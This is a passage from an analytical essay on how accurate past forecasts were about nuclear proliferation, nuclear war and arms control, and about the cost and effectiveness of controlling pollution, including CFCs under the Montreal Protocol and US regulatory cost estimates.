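Their estimates for China moved back and forth. In 1957 they thought China was more than a decade away, and in 1960 they said it could test between 1962 and 1964, which was correct. In 1962 they said the test might come several years after 1963 because the Soviet Union had cut back its help, but in 1963 they moved their estimate earlier again. They also expected a plutonium bomb, but China used highly enriched uranium, which the CIA had not expected it to have ready before 1966. Analysts expected India to test in 1967 or 1968, but it didn't test until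 1974. Yusuf says virtually no one expected India to test again and declare itself a nuclear power in 1998.

American analysts were worse at predicting how many weapons the Soviet Union would have. In 1957 they thought it might have 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had four. They correctly predicted that no new nuclear state would match the two superpowers, though a few independent experts disagreed.

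Forecasters expected the Soviet bomb too late and India's too early, and they erred in both directions about China's, so their errors about dates were not consistently alarmist. They were consistently wrong about how many states would try to build nuclear weapons.

### Mistaking ability for intention

According to Yusuf, forecasters made that error partly because they rarely distinguished between states that could build a bomb and states that wanted one. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it was physically able to. This was probably already untrue, since Beaton and the science writer John Maddox estimated in 1962 that Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957.

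A table in Beaton and Maddox's book provides a test of Healey's rule. For each of ten states, they gave the year by which it could build a bomb, none later than 1971, and the national mood towards doing so. They judged the mood to be in favour in China and West Germany and against in the other eight. China, India and Israel eventually built the bomb. Predicting that every capable state would build one would have been right for three of the ten states, while going by Beaton and Maddox's reading of the mood would have been right for seven.

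But a forecaster who predicted that none of them would build the bomb would also have been right about seven. Asking what states wanted avoided most false alarms, but it didn't identify India or Israel. Beaton and Maddox had cited both countries, along with Sweden and Canada, as examples of restraint they expected to last. A government can change its mind, so the ability to build a bomb is still worth watching.

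McNamara had made the same distinction in his memorandum. He rated China's motivation as high, Israel's as moderate to high, West Germany's as moderate, and that of the other five countries as low or unclear. Of the eight, only the two he rated highest built the bomb within ten years. Kennedy didn't mention these ratings in public, and Yusuf thinks the omission made independent experts more fearful.

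A forecaster who wrongly expected Sweden to build the bomb underestimated governance if Sweden wanted the bomb and a treaty stopped it. If Sweden never wanted the bomb enough to build it, the forecaster overestimated the danger, and we can't learn anything about governance from the error.

### A test with probabilities

Tetlock and colleagues provide the only scored test of such forecasts. They asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to judge how likely each of 21 candidates was to test and declare a nuclear weapon within 5, 10 and 25 years. Most of the candidates were states that had an active weapons programme, had abandoned one or were evidently able to start one.

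Three states did so by 2022: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists and India was only on the first, so the answer to five of the 42 questions was "yes", a base rate of 12% over 25 years.

Four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were experts on proliferation. Averaged over the three periods, the experts' Brier score was 0.034 and the other forecasters' was 0.057 (lower is better). A prediction of no change would have scored 0.08. The experts also did better than someone who knew the base rate would have, although the researchers took that rate from what actually happened, which nobody could have known in advance. The experts' advantage over "no change" came entirely from the longer periods. Over five years, the experts equalled the "no change" score and the other forecasters did slightly worse than it.

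The experts were much better at distinguishing states that would acquire nuclear weapons from those that wouldn't. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the events that happened and 9% to those that didn't, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. When the experts put the chance of a new nuclear state above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. The researchers had suspected the opposite, that specialists would exaggerate a danger on which their careers depended.

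Both groups still expected too much proliferation over the longest period, 25 years. Forecasters gave an average probability of about 18% to events that happened about 12% of the time, so their forecasts were too high by 6 percentage points. Five-year forecasts were too high by an average of 2 points, and ten-year forecasts were not too high on average. The 25-year error is in the direction Yusuf describes, but it is far smaller than the gap between Beaton's 32 states and the real number.

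Part of the difference may come from the method. These forecasters answered anonymously and in probabilities, so they had to make clear whether they meant that a state could build a bomb or that it would. They had also seen the earlier predictions fail for decades. One of them wrote in 1997 that many states could build the bomb but that "powerful forces deter them". The same forecaster thought that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea, which took nine years, was five to ten years away.

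Tetlock and colleagues infer from the pattern of forecasts that most of the proliferation experts shared this view. In 1997 the experts gave Pakistan a 58% chance of testing and declaring nuclear weapons within five years, and it did so the next year. India wasn't on the 1997 list, but its tests can't have astonished everyone as much as Yusuf suggests.

The same study suggests that this slight overestimate didn't reflect a general tendency to expect too much change. In 1997 the forecasters also judged 40 possible changes to national borders, including secessions. Nine of these (23%) happened within 25 years, and the forecasts were about 3 percentage points too low. Experts on borders and secession did no better than the other forecasters.

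Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were small, the measures of expertise were crude, and the forecasters had only about a minute to judge each state. The researchers chose slow-moving questions to give the forecasters a fair chance, in what they call a placid period of history. The scale went up in steps of 10%, so a forecaster who thought a state had a 3% chance had to answer zero. Zeros made up 65% of all answers. This rounding probably lowered the averages, so the true overestimate may have been larger than 6 points.

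The overestimate also depends on very few events. Of the ways the researchers thought history might easily have gone differently, the only one they found moderately plausible was Iran getting a bomb. Iran was on both lists of 21 candidates, so one Iranian test before the deadlines would have raised the 25-year base rate by nearly 5 percentage points and reduced the overestimate to about 1 point. The study is therefore good evidence that experts can forecast proliferation with some skill, but weak evidence that they are biased towards pessimism.

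### Forecasts of nuclear war

The physicist and novelist C. P. Snow made a famous forecast of nuclear war in a speech to American scientists in December 1960. He said it was certain that some of the bombs would go off within ten years at most. None were used in war during that time, so his forecast gets the worst possible Brier score.

But Snow had presented his audience with a choice between an agreement to restrict nuclear arms, which he admitted carried risks, and the certainty of disaster. In the second case, he expected that there would be no agreement on tests, the arms race would speed up, and China and several other states would have bombs within six years. China had one within four. The arms race continued, but governments signed a partial test ban in 1963 and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968. Since his condition was only partly met, it would be unfair to score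 his forecast as if it had been fully met. It is still fair to object to the word "certainty", since he couldn't have known that even an unrestricted arms race would lead to nuclear explosions by 1970.

Yusuf found that from the mid-1960s, most Western analysts assumed developing countries that acquired the bomb would be more reckless with it than the superpowers. India and Pakistan fought a limited war in 1999 and came close to another in 2001–02, but neither used a nuclear weapon. The American scholar Michael Mandelbaum was more accurate about the superpowers, predicting in 1983 that they would keep their weapons and continue to deter each other from using them.

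In 1997 Tetlock and colleagues asked their forecasters for the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation experts put it at 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, and the other forecasters said 13% and 18%. Nobody had used one by 2022, so the experts scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts' average Brier score on these questions would have been worse than the others', at 0.85 compared with 0.73.

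The two groups gave similar longer-term forecasts. The experts put the chance of nuclear use within a century, by 2097, at 40%, and the others put it at 42%. Forecasters who thought deterrence was fragile expected more war, but the fact that deterrence survived for 25 years doesn't settle who was right, especially given several close calls during the Cold War.

### Forecasts of arms control and world government

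The first proposals for controlling the bomb were far more ambitious than anything governments later adopted. In March 1946 a group advising the US State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, published what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The group didn't believe inspectors could police national nuclear programmes. In a passage Yusuf quotes, it wrote that rivalry and fear would put such a system under so much pressure that "no degree of ingenuity or technical competence" could cope. It proposed instead that an international authority run all the dangerous work, from uranium mines to reactors.

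Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, took a stricter version to the United Nations that June. Under the Baruch Plan, no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up the veto. The plan had effectively failed by the end of the year.

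Many atomic scientists went further and campaigned for a world government. In *Unpopular Essays* (1950), the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something unforeseeable happened, one of three things would occur before the end of the century: the end of human life, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single world government with a monopoly of the major weapons. None of the three had occurred by the end of 2000.

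Russell and the Acheson–Lilienthal group were right that an arms race would follow if states kept control of their own programmes. They were wrong that only a very strong form of governance could prevent a disaster. States later accepted a much weaker form, based largely on the inspections that the group had dismissed, and the weapons spread slowly under it. If these weaker measures were the reason for that outcome, people who thought that survival required world government underestimated what such measures could do.

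Later governance forecasts in Yusuf's survey have a mixed record. In January 1966, American intelligence judged that the superpowers might be unwilling to prioritize stopping the spread of the bomb over their other aims. Two years later, the superpowers jointly sponsored the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1990, the American analysts Joseph Pilat and Robert Pendley warned that most developing countries might refuse to renew the treaty in 1995 if the superpowers hadn't made large cuts in their arsenals. The members extended it indefinitely, but the superpowers had agreed to large cuts by then, so the warning was never really tested.

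Pessimistic forecasts about other agreements were more accurate. Around 1990, experts saw no chance of a complete ban on nuclear tests. Governments finished negotiating one in 1996, but the United States has never ratified it and it has not come into force. Expectations of full disarmament were highest in the 1950s and fell steadily, and the later forecasters who called it unrealistic have been right so far. In 2004, a United Nations panel warned that the non-proliferation system could soon erode irreversibly, leading to a "cascade of proliferation". Only North Korea has acquired nuclear weapons since then.

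These cases suggest that forecasters underestimated how willing governments were to limit who has the bomb, and at first overestimated how willing they were to give it up. The sample is small and Yusuf chose it for other purposes, but it is a better guide to the accuracy of governance forecasts than the number of nuclear states, which depends on many things besides governance.

### What kept the number low?

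The treaty the superpowers sponsored, usually called the NPT, opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It recognises the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear states. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they aren't diverting material from power stations and laboratories. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear states promise to work towards disarmament.

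Six states acquired the bomb in the 25 years before the treaty came into force, and only four have done so in the 56 years since: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. The slowdown is consistent with the treaty having worked, but members may have kept their promise mainly because most of them had never intended to build a bomb. States that wanted one could stay out, as India, Pakistan and Israel did, and South Africa joined only after dismantling its weapons. North Korea joined, then announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty probably still influenced undecided states, because inspections made a secret programme riskier and gave each state some assurance about its neighbours.

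American protection may also help explain why so few countries have nuclear weapons. In 1960 American intelligence predicted that West Germany, Canada, Australia, Japan and most European countries would rather cooperate with the United States than build their own bombs, as long as they could rely on its promise to defend them. This conditional forecast about governance held up well. Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Toward a More Proliferated World?*, add that the United States has used this protection to discourage allies from seeking the bomb, by threatening to reduce it or offering to strengthen it when they showed interest. They credit the low number of nuclear states to these guarantees, the treaties, and penalties such as sanctions for states caught building weapons.

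The French political scientist Benoît Pelopidas is more sceptical of the guarantees. *The Oracles of Proliferation* (Pelopidas, 2011) points out that Britain and France built the bomb despite having American protection, while many states without a guarantee did not. Britain is a poor example, because it decided to build a bomb in 1947, two years before NATO was founded. France is a better one, and so are neutral Sweden and Switzerland, which explored building the bomb but gave it up without a guarantee. A guarantee was neither necessary nor sufficient to keep a state from building the bomb, though it could still have been decisive for a country such as West Germany.

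Pelopidas's larger argument is that the word "proliferation" shaped how forecasters thought. The term comes from biology, where it describes cells multiplying by division, and the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter applied it to nuclear weapons in 1961. Pelopidas argues that the metaphor made the spread of the bomb look automatic and encouraged experts to expect a chain reaction in which each new nuclear state would prompt its neighbours to build weapons too. In his view, it also led experts to remember the states that unexpectedly built the bomb and soon forget those that unexpectedly decided against it.

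Pelopidas's evidence against the chain reaction is fairly strong. Egypt started a weapons programme in the 1950s, when few people knew of Israel's and Egypt had the stronger conventional forces. By the early 1970s, Israel's programme was better known, Egypt had lost the 1967 war, and it had no reliable promise of Soviet protection. Under the chain-reaction theory, Egypt should then have pursued a bomb, but it gave up. By Pelopidas's count, 39 states have engaged in some nuclear activity with possible military uses, 28 have abandoned it, and only ten have acquired the bomb. He also counts eleven nuclear-armed states in 1991, including India and three former Soviet republics, and only seven in 1996. By then South Africa had dismantled its arsenal, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had returned the Soviet weapons they had inherited.

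The count of 28 probably exaggerates how many states changed their minds. Pelopidas includes states whether or not they had decided to pursue a bomb, so some may never have wanted one. The metaphor can't have started the pessimism, because Healey's rule and a study by the National Planning Association, an American research group, both appeared in 1960, before Wohlstetter used the word. The study listed twelve countries that could build nuclear weapons within five years. It seems more likely that experts adopted the metaphor because they already believed nuclear weapons would spread automatically, and that it then made the belief harder to question.

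His figures show how much a base rate depends on the reference class. About 5% of the world's states have nuclear weapons, but about a quarter of those that ever engaged in the relevant activity acquired them. A forecaster who starts from a list of suspects will therefore expect much more proliferation than one who starts from all states.

Governments also helped nuclear weapons spread. Yusuf reports that France gave Israel substantial help and that China did the same for Pakistan. Pelopidas notes that American presidents put other aims ahead of stopping either programme. People who feared a failure of governance were right about these cases, but they expected many more than occurred.

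### Will restraint last?

Yusuf ended his survey by correctly forecasting that the nuclear world of 2020 would look much like that of 2009, with at most modest growth in the number of nuclear states. He had noticed how often alarmists had been wrong, so he stayed close to a baseline of no change. He was less successful in predicting that the smaller nuclear powers would be content with small arsenals, since China and North Korea were both expanding theirs by 2020.

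Brewer and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the same method will keep working. Looking ten to twenty years ahead from 2020, they identified trends that weaken the barriers they credit with keeping the number of nuclear-armed countries low. American allies trusted American protection less. Russia and China were selling nuclear technology with fewer conditions, and other countries were finding ways around American sanctions. Rivalry between the great powers was making it harder for them to cooperate against new nuclear programmes. Arms control has weakened further since then. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

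The new warnings don't predict how many nuclear states there will be, so nobody will be able to measure how far off they were. Experts made similar arguments in the 1970s, when they thought the United States was overstretched and would lose its allies' confidence. They expected Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to build bombs as a result, but none of them did. That is a reason to discount the new warnings somewhat. However, American security guarantees still held at the time, so the low rate of proliferation among allies then may be a poor guide to a period without strong American alliances.

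Of the four explanations, late technology explains almost none of the gap between the forecasts and today's nine nuclear states, because dozens of countries became able to build the bomb and didn't. An overstated hazard explains a large part, since forecasters assumed that many states wanted the bomb when they didn't. Governance explains another substantial part, most clearly among American allies and probably among undecided members of the NPT, but nobody has measured its effect separately from that of the overstated hazard. Luck had a smaller effect on the number of nuclear states, since one or two more would have narrowed the gap only slightly, but it may have played a very large role in the absence of nuclear war.

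## Were the difficulty and cost of controlling pollution overestimated?

The effects of governance are easier to measure for pollution than for nuclear weapons. Scientists can often calculate how much damage a pollutant would have done if nobody had controlled it. Regulators also publish what they expect a rule to cost, so economists can compare the estimate with the actual cost.

### From a hypothesis to a treaty

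The ozone layer is a region of the stratosphere in which ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that it was threatened by chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. CFCs are so stable that they last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine atoms then destroy ozone in a cycle of reactions that doesn't use them up, so each atom can destroy ozone repeatedly.

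Molina and Rowland forecast a hazard from CFCs, which were already in wide use. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) report in *What would have happened to the ozone layer* that CFC production had been growing by 12 to 17% a year. They also cite a 1979 prediction that the world would lose 15 to 18% of its ozone if CFCs added 5.5 to 7 parts per billion of chlorine to the stratosphere.

In 1985 scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, which nobody had predicted. They later traced this "ozone hole" to clouds that form in the stratosphere during the polar winter. Reactions on the cloud particles turn harmless chlorine compounds into forms that destroy ozone quickly when sunlight returns. The early calculations had left out these reactions, so the hazard forecasts missed the worst regional damage.

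Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. At first it only required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and under those terms chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising. Governments then tightened the treaty repeatedly, and industrial countries had almost stopped producing CFCs by 1996. Every country has now ratified it. Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026) reports a World Meteorological Organization estimate that countries have phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances.

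Richard Stolarski, a NASA scientist who helped work out the chemistry of ozone in the 1970s, told NASA Earth Observatory, "I didn't think that the Montreal Protocol would work as well as it has," and added that he had been naive about the politics. Although he was an expert on the hazard, he was too pessimistic about governing it. But he was recalling his opinion some twenty years later and gave no probability, and other experts may have been more optimistic.

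### The cost of replacing CFCs

Cost forecasts are better documented. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) describes work by the economist James Hammitt, who compared two American forecasts with what happened. The research organisation RAND published one in May 1986, sixteen months before the treaty, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the other in August 1988, eleven months after it.

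Hammitt measured cost by the market price of CFCs. The American government limited consumption with permits, and as it issued fewer, the price rose. Firms had a reason to replace CFCs when doing so cost less than buying them. The price at each stage was therefore roughly the cost of the most expensive replacement made so far.

RAND's estimates of the cost of reducing CFC use were too high overall. When the price reached $6 to $8 a kilogram, consumption of two major CFCs was already 40 to 60% below the forecast baseline. RAND's estimate for a third CFC, the solvent CFC-113, was about right.

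The main reason for the overestimate was that new substitutes arrived sooner than expected. In 1986 nobody had a commercial process for making HFC-134a, and the original cost analysis didn't account for the possibility that it could replace CFCs in refrigeration. From 1991 most new American cars used HFC-134a in their air conditioners. Two other new compounds replaced CFCs in making foam. Users of CFC-113 relied less on new chemicals and more on switching to other solvents or changing their production to need less solvent.

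The EPA, by contrast, underestimated the cost overall, although its more pessimistic scenario was reasonably accurate for the cuts of 1990 and 1991. Hammitt attributes part of the underestimate to the amendments, which brought the cuts forward before the cheapest new technologies were ready. The EPA had not expected governments to act so quickly.

Companies don't always have an interest in exaggerating the cost of a rule. The chemical company DuPont owned patents on several promising substitutes for CFCs, so it may have seen the end of CFCs as a chance to gain customers. This probably made the CFC treaty easier to agree on than rules that only impose costs on an industry.

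The HFCs used as substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016 to phase them down. WMO counts 164 parties to the amendment and expects it to avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by the end of the century. The cost of switching to HFC-134a therefore did not include the later cost of replacing it.

### Simulating a world without controls

People heeded the warnings about CFCs, so Newman's team used a computer model to calculate what would have happened to the ozone layer without controls. The model combined the chemistry of the stratosphere with its temperature and winds. These affect each other, since losing ozone cools the air and cooler air can speed up the loss.

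The simulation began in 1974, as if nobody had discovered the danger. Production of CFCs and similar substances then grew by 3% a year until 2065. At that rate production doubles about every 23 years. The main results were:

| Simulated date | What happened without controls |
|---|---|
| 2020 | The world had lost 17% of its ozone compared with 1980, and a hole formed over the Arctic as well as the Antarctic |
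| Shortly before 2040 | Average ozone over the whole globe fell below 220 Dobson units, the usual threshold for an ozone hole |
| 2052–2058 | Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics collapsed to almost nothing |
| 2065 | The world had lost 67% of its ozone |

By 2065, the ultraviolet index would have passed 30 at noon in midsummer at the latitudes of southern Europe and much of the United States. The index measures sunburn risk, and 10 counts as extreme. Fair skin would have burned in about five minutes instead of fifteen, and DNA-damaging radiation would have risen by about 550%.

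The tropical collapse surprised the researchers. As ozone disappeared, air rose faster over the tropics and cooled as it rose. Eventually the air became cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. These destroyed more ozone, which cooled the air further and accelerated the process.

To check the model, the researchers also ran it with the real history of ozone-depleting substances. It reproduced past ozone levels well, though its values were slightly too high. In a run based on expected future emissions, chlorine peaked at 3.4 parts per billion and then fell by 0.8% a year. Satellite measurements showed about 3.6 parts per billion in 2006 and the same rate of decline. A simpler model with different chemistry and dynamics produced very similar ozone losses after 2000 in the scenario without controls.

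In the simulation, chlorine in the upper stratosphere reached 9 parts per billion around 2019, when global ozone had fallen by about 17%. The 1979 prediction was for a loss of that size at a somewhat lower level of chlorine. The comparison is rough, partly because bromine also destroys ozone, but it suggests that the early forecasters did not greatly exaggerate the average global loss.

The model has known gaps. The researchers fixed the sea temperatures in advance, so the extra CFCs, which are also greenhouse gases, couldn't warm the oceans. They also left out most chemistry in the lower atmosphere and didn't let the changed air circulation shorten how long CFCs last. Stolarski, a member of the team, said the quantities might not be exactly right.

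Emissions are more uncertain than the chemistry. The assumed 3% growth in emissions was far below the rate before 1974. An earlier simulation that assumed 5 to 7% growth found a 10% loss of ozone by 1999. Ozone fell roughly in proportion to the rise in chlorine, so slower growth in emissions would have delayed the damage but not prevented it, as long as chlorine kept rising.

It is much harder to believe that people would have done nothing until 2065. Long before then, they would have noticed ozone holes over both poles and sunburn within minutes, and would probably have restricted CFCs. The 67% loss is therefore a conditional forecast of what would happen if nobody ever acted, and doesn't measure how much better the Montreal Protocol was than a treaty governments might have signed ten or twenty years later. The 17% loss by 2020 is a better guide to what early action achieved, though it too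 assumes that nobody acted for decades.

Stolarski also said that the simulated damage was slightly worse than he had expected, so he had underestimated both the danger and the response to it. These two errors partly cancel out in a forecast of how much ozone the world would lose, so a forecaster who makes both can get the overall harm about right and still be wrong about governance.

### Recovery so far

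WMO and the UN Environment Programme sponsor a scientific assessment of the ozone layer every four years. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* summarises the 2022 edition, which projects that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full 2026 edition is due at the end of the year.

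Recovery is slow because CFCs can remain in the atmosphere for 50 to 100 years. Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 Antarctic hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, the hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. One small hole is weak evidence of recovery because weather makes the hole vary from year to year. But the long-term trend and the fall in chlorine both fit the forecasts of recovery.

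### Costs before and after 25 rules

Ozone could be an exception that people remember because it went well. Harrington and colleagues collected a larger sample of 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. For each one, a regulator had estimated the cost before the rule took effect, and somebody had later made a reasonably detailed estimate of the actual cost. Most of the rules came from the EPA and the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). They counted an original estimate as accurate if the later figure was within 25% of it or within its stated range of error.

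Harrington's team asked about three things: how much pollution or exposure the rule removed, the cost of removing each unit, and the total cost. Their results for the regulators' estimates were:

| Estimate | Too high | About right | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount removed | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

The study found that regulators had overestimated total cost for twelve rules and underestimated it for two. People often quote it as finding six underestimates of total cost, because its summary says so, but those six were underestimates of the cost per unit. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000), the published version of the study, enlarged the sample to 28 rules and found that total cost had been overestimated for fourteen and underestimated for three.

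The difference between unit cost and total cost matters for judging governance. Suppose a regulator expects factories to remove 100 tons of a pollutant at $10 a ton, for a total of $1,000. If the factories find a better method and remove all 100 tons at $5 a ton, the total is $500 and the regulator was too pessimistic. If they remove only 50 tons at $10 a ton, the total is also $500, but the unit cost was as expected and the public got half the expected reduction in pollution.

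The sample includes rules of both kinds. OSHA's 1974 limit on vinyl chloride, a gas used in making plastic, is a clear example of control being cheaper than forecast. A consultant had argued that the limit was infeasible, and the most credible advance estimate of the cost was $1 billion. Within a year of the rule, a company began selling a process that removed the gas from the plastic more effectively, and the industry spent about a quarter of that amount.

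But OSHA's 1976 rule on coke oven fumes was cheap mainly because firms didn't fully comply. OSHA's consultant expected three steel companies to spend about $91 million, but they spent $5 to $7 million. Employers also spent much less than expected on a 1978 lead rule because they gave workers protective gear and improved hygiene instead of cleaning the air. In 1994, lead in the plants' air was still above the legal limit. In both cases, each unit of real control cost more than OSHA had expected, which may be why firms did less of it.

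In other cases, the cost was overestimated because the problem was smaller than the regulator thought. A consultant's estimate for OSHA's 1972 asbestos rule was about twice the true cost because the consultant assumed that workers were breathing in much more asbestos than they were. The lower cost was therefore not evidence that regulation works better than people expect.

Of the twelve rules whose total cost was overestimated, only seven also had an overestimated cost per unit. The unit cost estimate was about right for two and too low for the other three. So the usual lesson, that controlling pollution costs less than regulators expect, fits seven of those twelve rules.

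### Why regulators' estimates were too high

Where estimates of unit costs were too high, the most common explanation was unforeseen innovation. Regulators often have to show that firms can meet a rule with existing technology, so they base the estimate on that technology. Firms can then choose something cheaper, which makes the estimate closer to a maximum than to a forecast of what they will spend.

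Sometimes people only had to change their habits. American officials estimated that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 cattle if the government set a strict limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene. After it did, farmers took steps to protect their herds and had to destroy only three cows. This closely resembles Schubert's sleepwalk bias, because the officials had estimated the limit's effect on farmers who did nothing about it.

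Some of the overestimates came from the way regulators prepare rules. Agencies often soften a rule after estimating its cost, without updating the estimate. Firms also complain when an estimate is too low, so regulators correct those errors, but nobody has the same reason to complain when an estimate is too high. Harrington and colleagues find evidence for each of these explanations, but say their sample is too small to show which matters most.

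Governments tend to make the opposite mistake with their own building projects and weapons, underestimating the cost. An agency and its contractor both want the project to go ahead, so neither has much reason to challenge a low estimate. The planning fallacy may affect both kinds of forecast, but firms usually oppose a pollution rule and so challenge a low estimate of its cost.

Delay may also explain some of the savings. If an industry delays a rule by predicting ruinous costs, engineers have longer to find a cheap way to comply, and the prediction turns out to be too high. The forecast would then be partly self-defeating, since it might have been nearly right if the government had acted at once. But delay doesn't always lower costs. The EPA's vehicle inspection programme started years late, and the cost per vehicle was still slightly higher than expected.

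Industry forecasts were worse than those of regulators. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) describes a review of twelve rules. Every industry estimate was too high, and eleven were more than double the later cost. For California's low-emission cars, the industry expected an extra $788 per car in 1994 and the state's regulator expected $114. The regulator's later survey put the cost at $83. These figures are a good reason to discount an affected industry's predictions, but those predictions may reflect bargaining more than sincere beliefs about governance.

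### The market in sulphur dioxide permits

In 1990 the United States created a market to reduce sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. The government limited total emissions from power stations and gave companies permits to emit one ton each. A company that could cut emissions cheaply could sell its spare permits to one that couldn't, so the price of a permit indicated the cost of removing one more ton.

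Supporters of regulation often compare an early industry forecast of up to $1,500 a ton with actual prices of about $75 in 1997 and $150 in early 1999. That suggests an overestimate of ten times or more. Harrington and colleagues cite the economist Dallas Burtraw, who thinks the fair comparison is between a forecast of $250 and a price of about $125. Costs look different again when we compare what the programme's main forecast from 1990 said about each phase with later estimates:

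| | 1990 forecast | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of removing one more ton, first phase | $199–226 | $180 |
| Total yearly cost, first phase | $450–860 million | $726–832 million |
| Cost of removing one more ton, second phase | $564–740 | $276–498 |
| Total yearly cost, second phase | $1.6–5.3 billion | $1.0–1.8 billion |

The later estimates for the second phase are also forecasts, because that phase only began in 2000. In the first phase, the total cost was within the range people had expected, even though permits were cheap. Companies had built expensive equipment to clean their smoke and cut emissions by more than the law required so they could save permits for later.

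Several things made permits cheaper than forecast. The cleaning equipment removed about 95% of the sulphur, rather than the 80 to 85% forecasters had assumed, and it broke down less often. Engineers discovered that older boilers could burn a mixture with 40% low-sulphur coal, compared with the 5% they had thought possible. The market let companies use whichever method was cheapest, so the design of the law was partly responsible for the lower price.

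Some of the credit also belongs to the earlier deregulation of rail freight, which had made it much cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from the western states. Burtraw estimates that this and other outside changes would have cut emissions by about two million tons without the new programme. Regulators had therefore overestimated how much the programme itself would have to cut. Permit prices also rose far above 1990s levels for a time in the mid-2000s, when companies expected stricter limits, so the comparison with forecasts depends on the years we choose.

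Forecasts overestimated the costs of seven of the eight market-based rules in the sample of 25, and the data for the eighth were inadequate. This may mean that flexible rules are more likely to cost less than forecast. But economists especially like such rules and study them more often, and Harrington's team worries that this biased the sample towards overestimates.

### Do overestimates prove bias?

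The economist David Simpson accepts that most estimates were too high but argues that this doesn't prove regulators are biased. An unbiased forecaster's errors cancel out over many cases, yet Simpson shows that unbiased forecasts can still look too high by both of the usual tests.

One test takes the estimated cost of each rule, divides it by the actual cost, and averages the results. Suppose a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million. The best estimate is $100 million. With two such rules, one of which turns out cheap and the other expensive, the estimates add up to $200 million and so do the actual costs. The average ratio is nevertheless

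½ × (100 ÷ 50) + ½ × (100 ÷ 150) = 1⅓.

This looks like an overestimate of a third, although the forecaster's errors average zero. Because the forecast is divided by the actual cost, a cost below the forecast raises the average ratio more than a cost equally far above the forecast lowers it.

The other test counts how often estimates are too high. It is misleading if a few rules cost far more than estimated. For example, a regulator might estimate that five rules will cost $100 million each. If four cost $70 million and one costs $220 million, the regulator overestimated four of the five, but the estimated and actual totals are again equal, at $500 million.

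Costs probably do follow such a pattern, because the total depends on several uncertain numbers multiplied together. If the cost per factory and the number of factories are both higher than expected, the total can be enormous. But this explanation requires some rules whose costs exceeded the estimates by very large sums, and Harrington's sample doesn't contain any. The only two rules whose total costs were underestimated were comparatively small, and overestimates were more common among the larger rules. Simpson's argument is statistically correct, but it is less convincing as an explanation of these results.

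Simpson also tried a better test, which fits a line through pairs of estimated and actual costs. If the estimates are unbiased, the line should pass through zero and have a slope of one. He found usable figures for only 18 rules, just one of which came from the EPA. The slope was 0.948, with a standard error of 0.084, and the line passed close to zero, so he couldn't reject the hypothesis that the estimates were unbiased.

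The test covered too few rules to exclude a moderate bias, since a slope of 0.8 would also roughly fit the data. The published version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), acknowledges that limited and noisy data can't strongly support the claim of no bias. Simpson concludes more firmly that the estimates were inaccurate, with the ratio of estimated to actual cost ranging from about 0.2 to 11.

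Other reviews also suggest that costs were overestimated, but less strongly than Harrington's. Simpson reports that in 2005 the US Office of Management and Budget reviewed cost estimates for 40 rules and found 16 too high, 12 too low and 12 about right. Some of those rules were also in Harrington's sample, so the two reviews are not independent. A modest tendency to overestimate the cost of rules seems likely, but there is no good basis for cutting every estimate by a fixed percentage.

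### Did the rules work as well as expected?

A rule can both cost less and achieve less than forecast. Resources for the Future, the research group where Harrington's team worked, later reviewed the benefits of environmental rules as well as their costs. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of regulation, the group checked 22 estimates of benefits and found that ten were too high by at least 25%, six were about right and six were too low.

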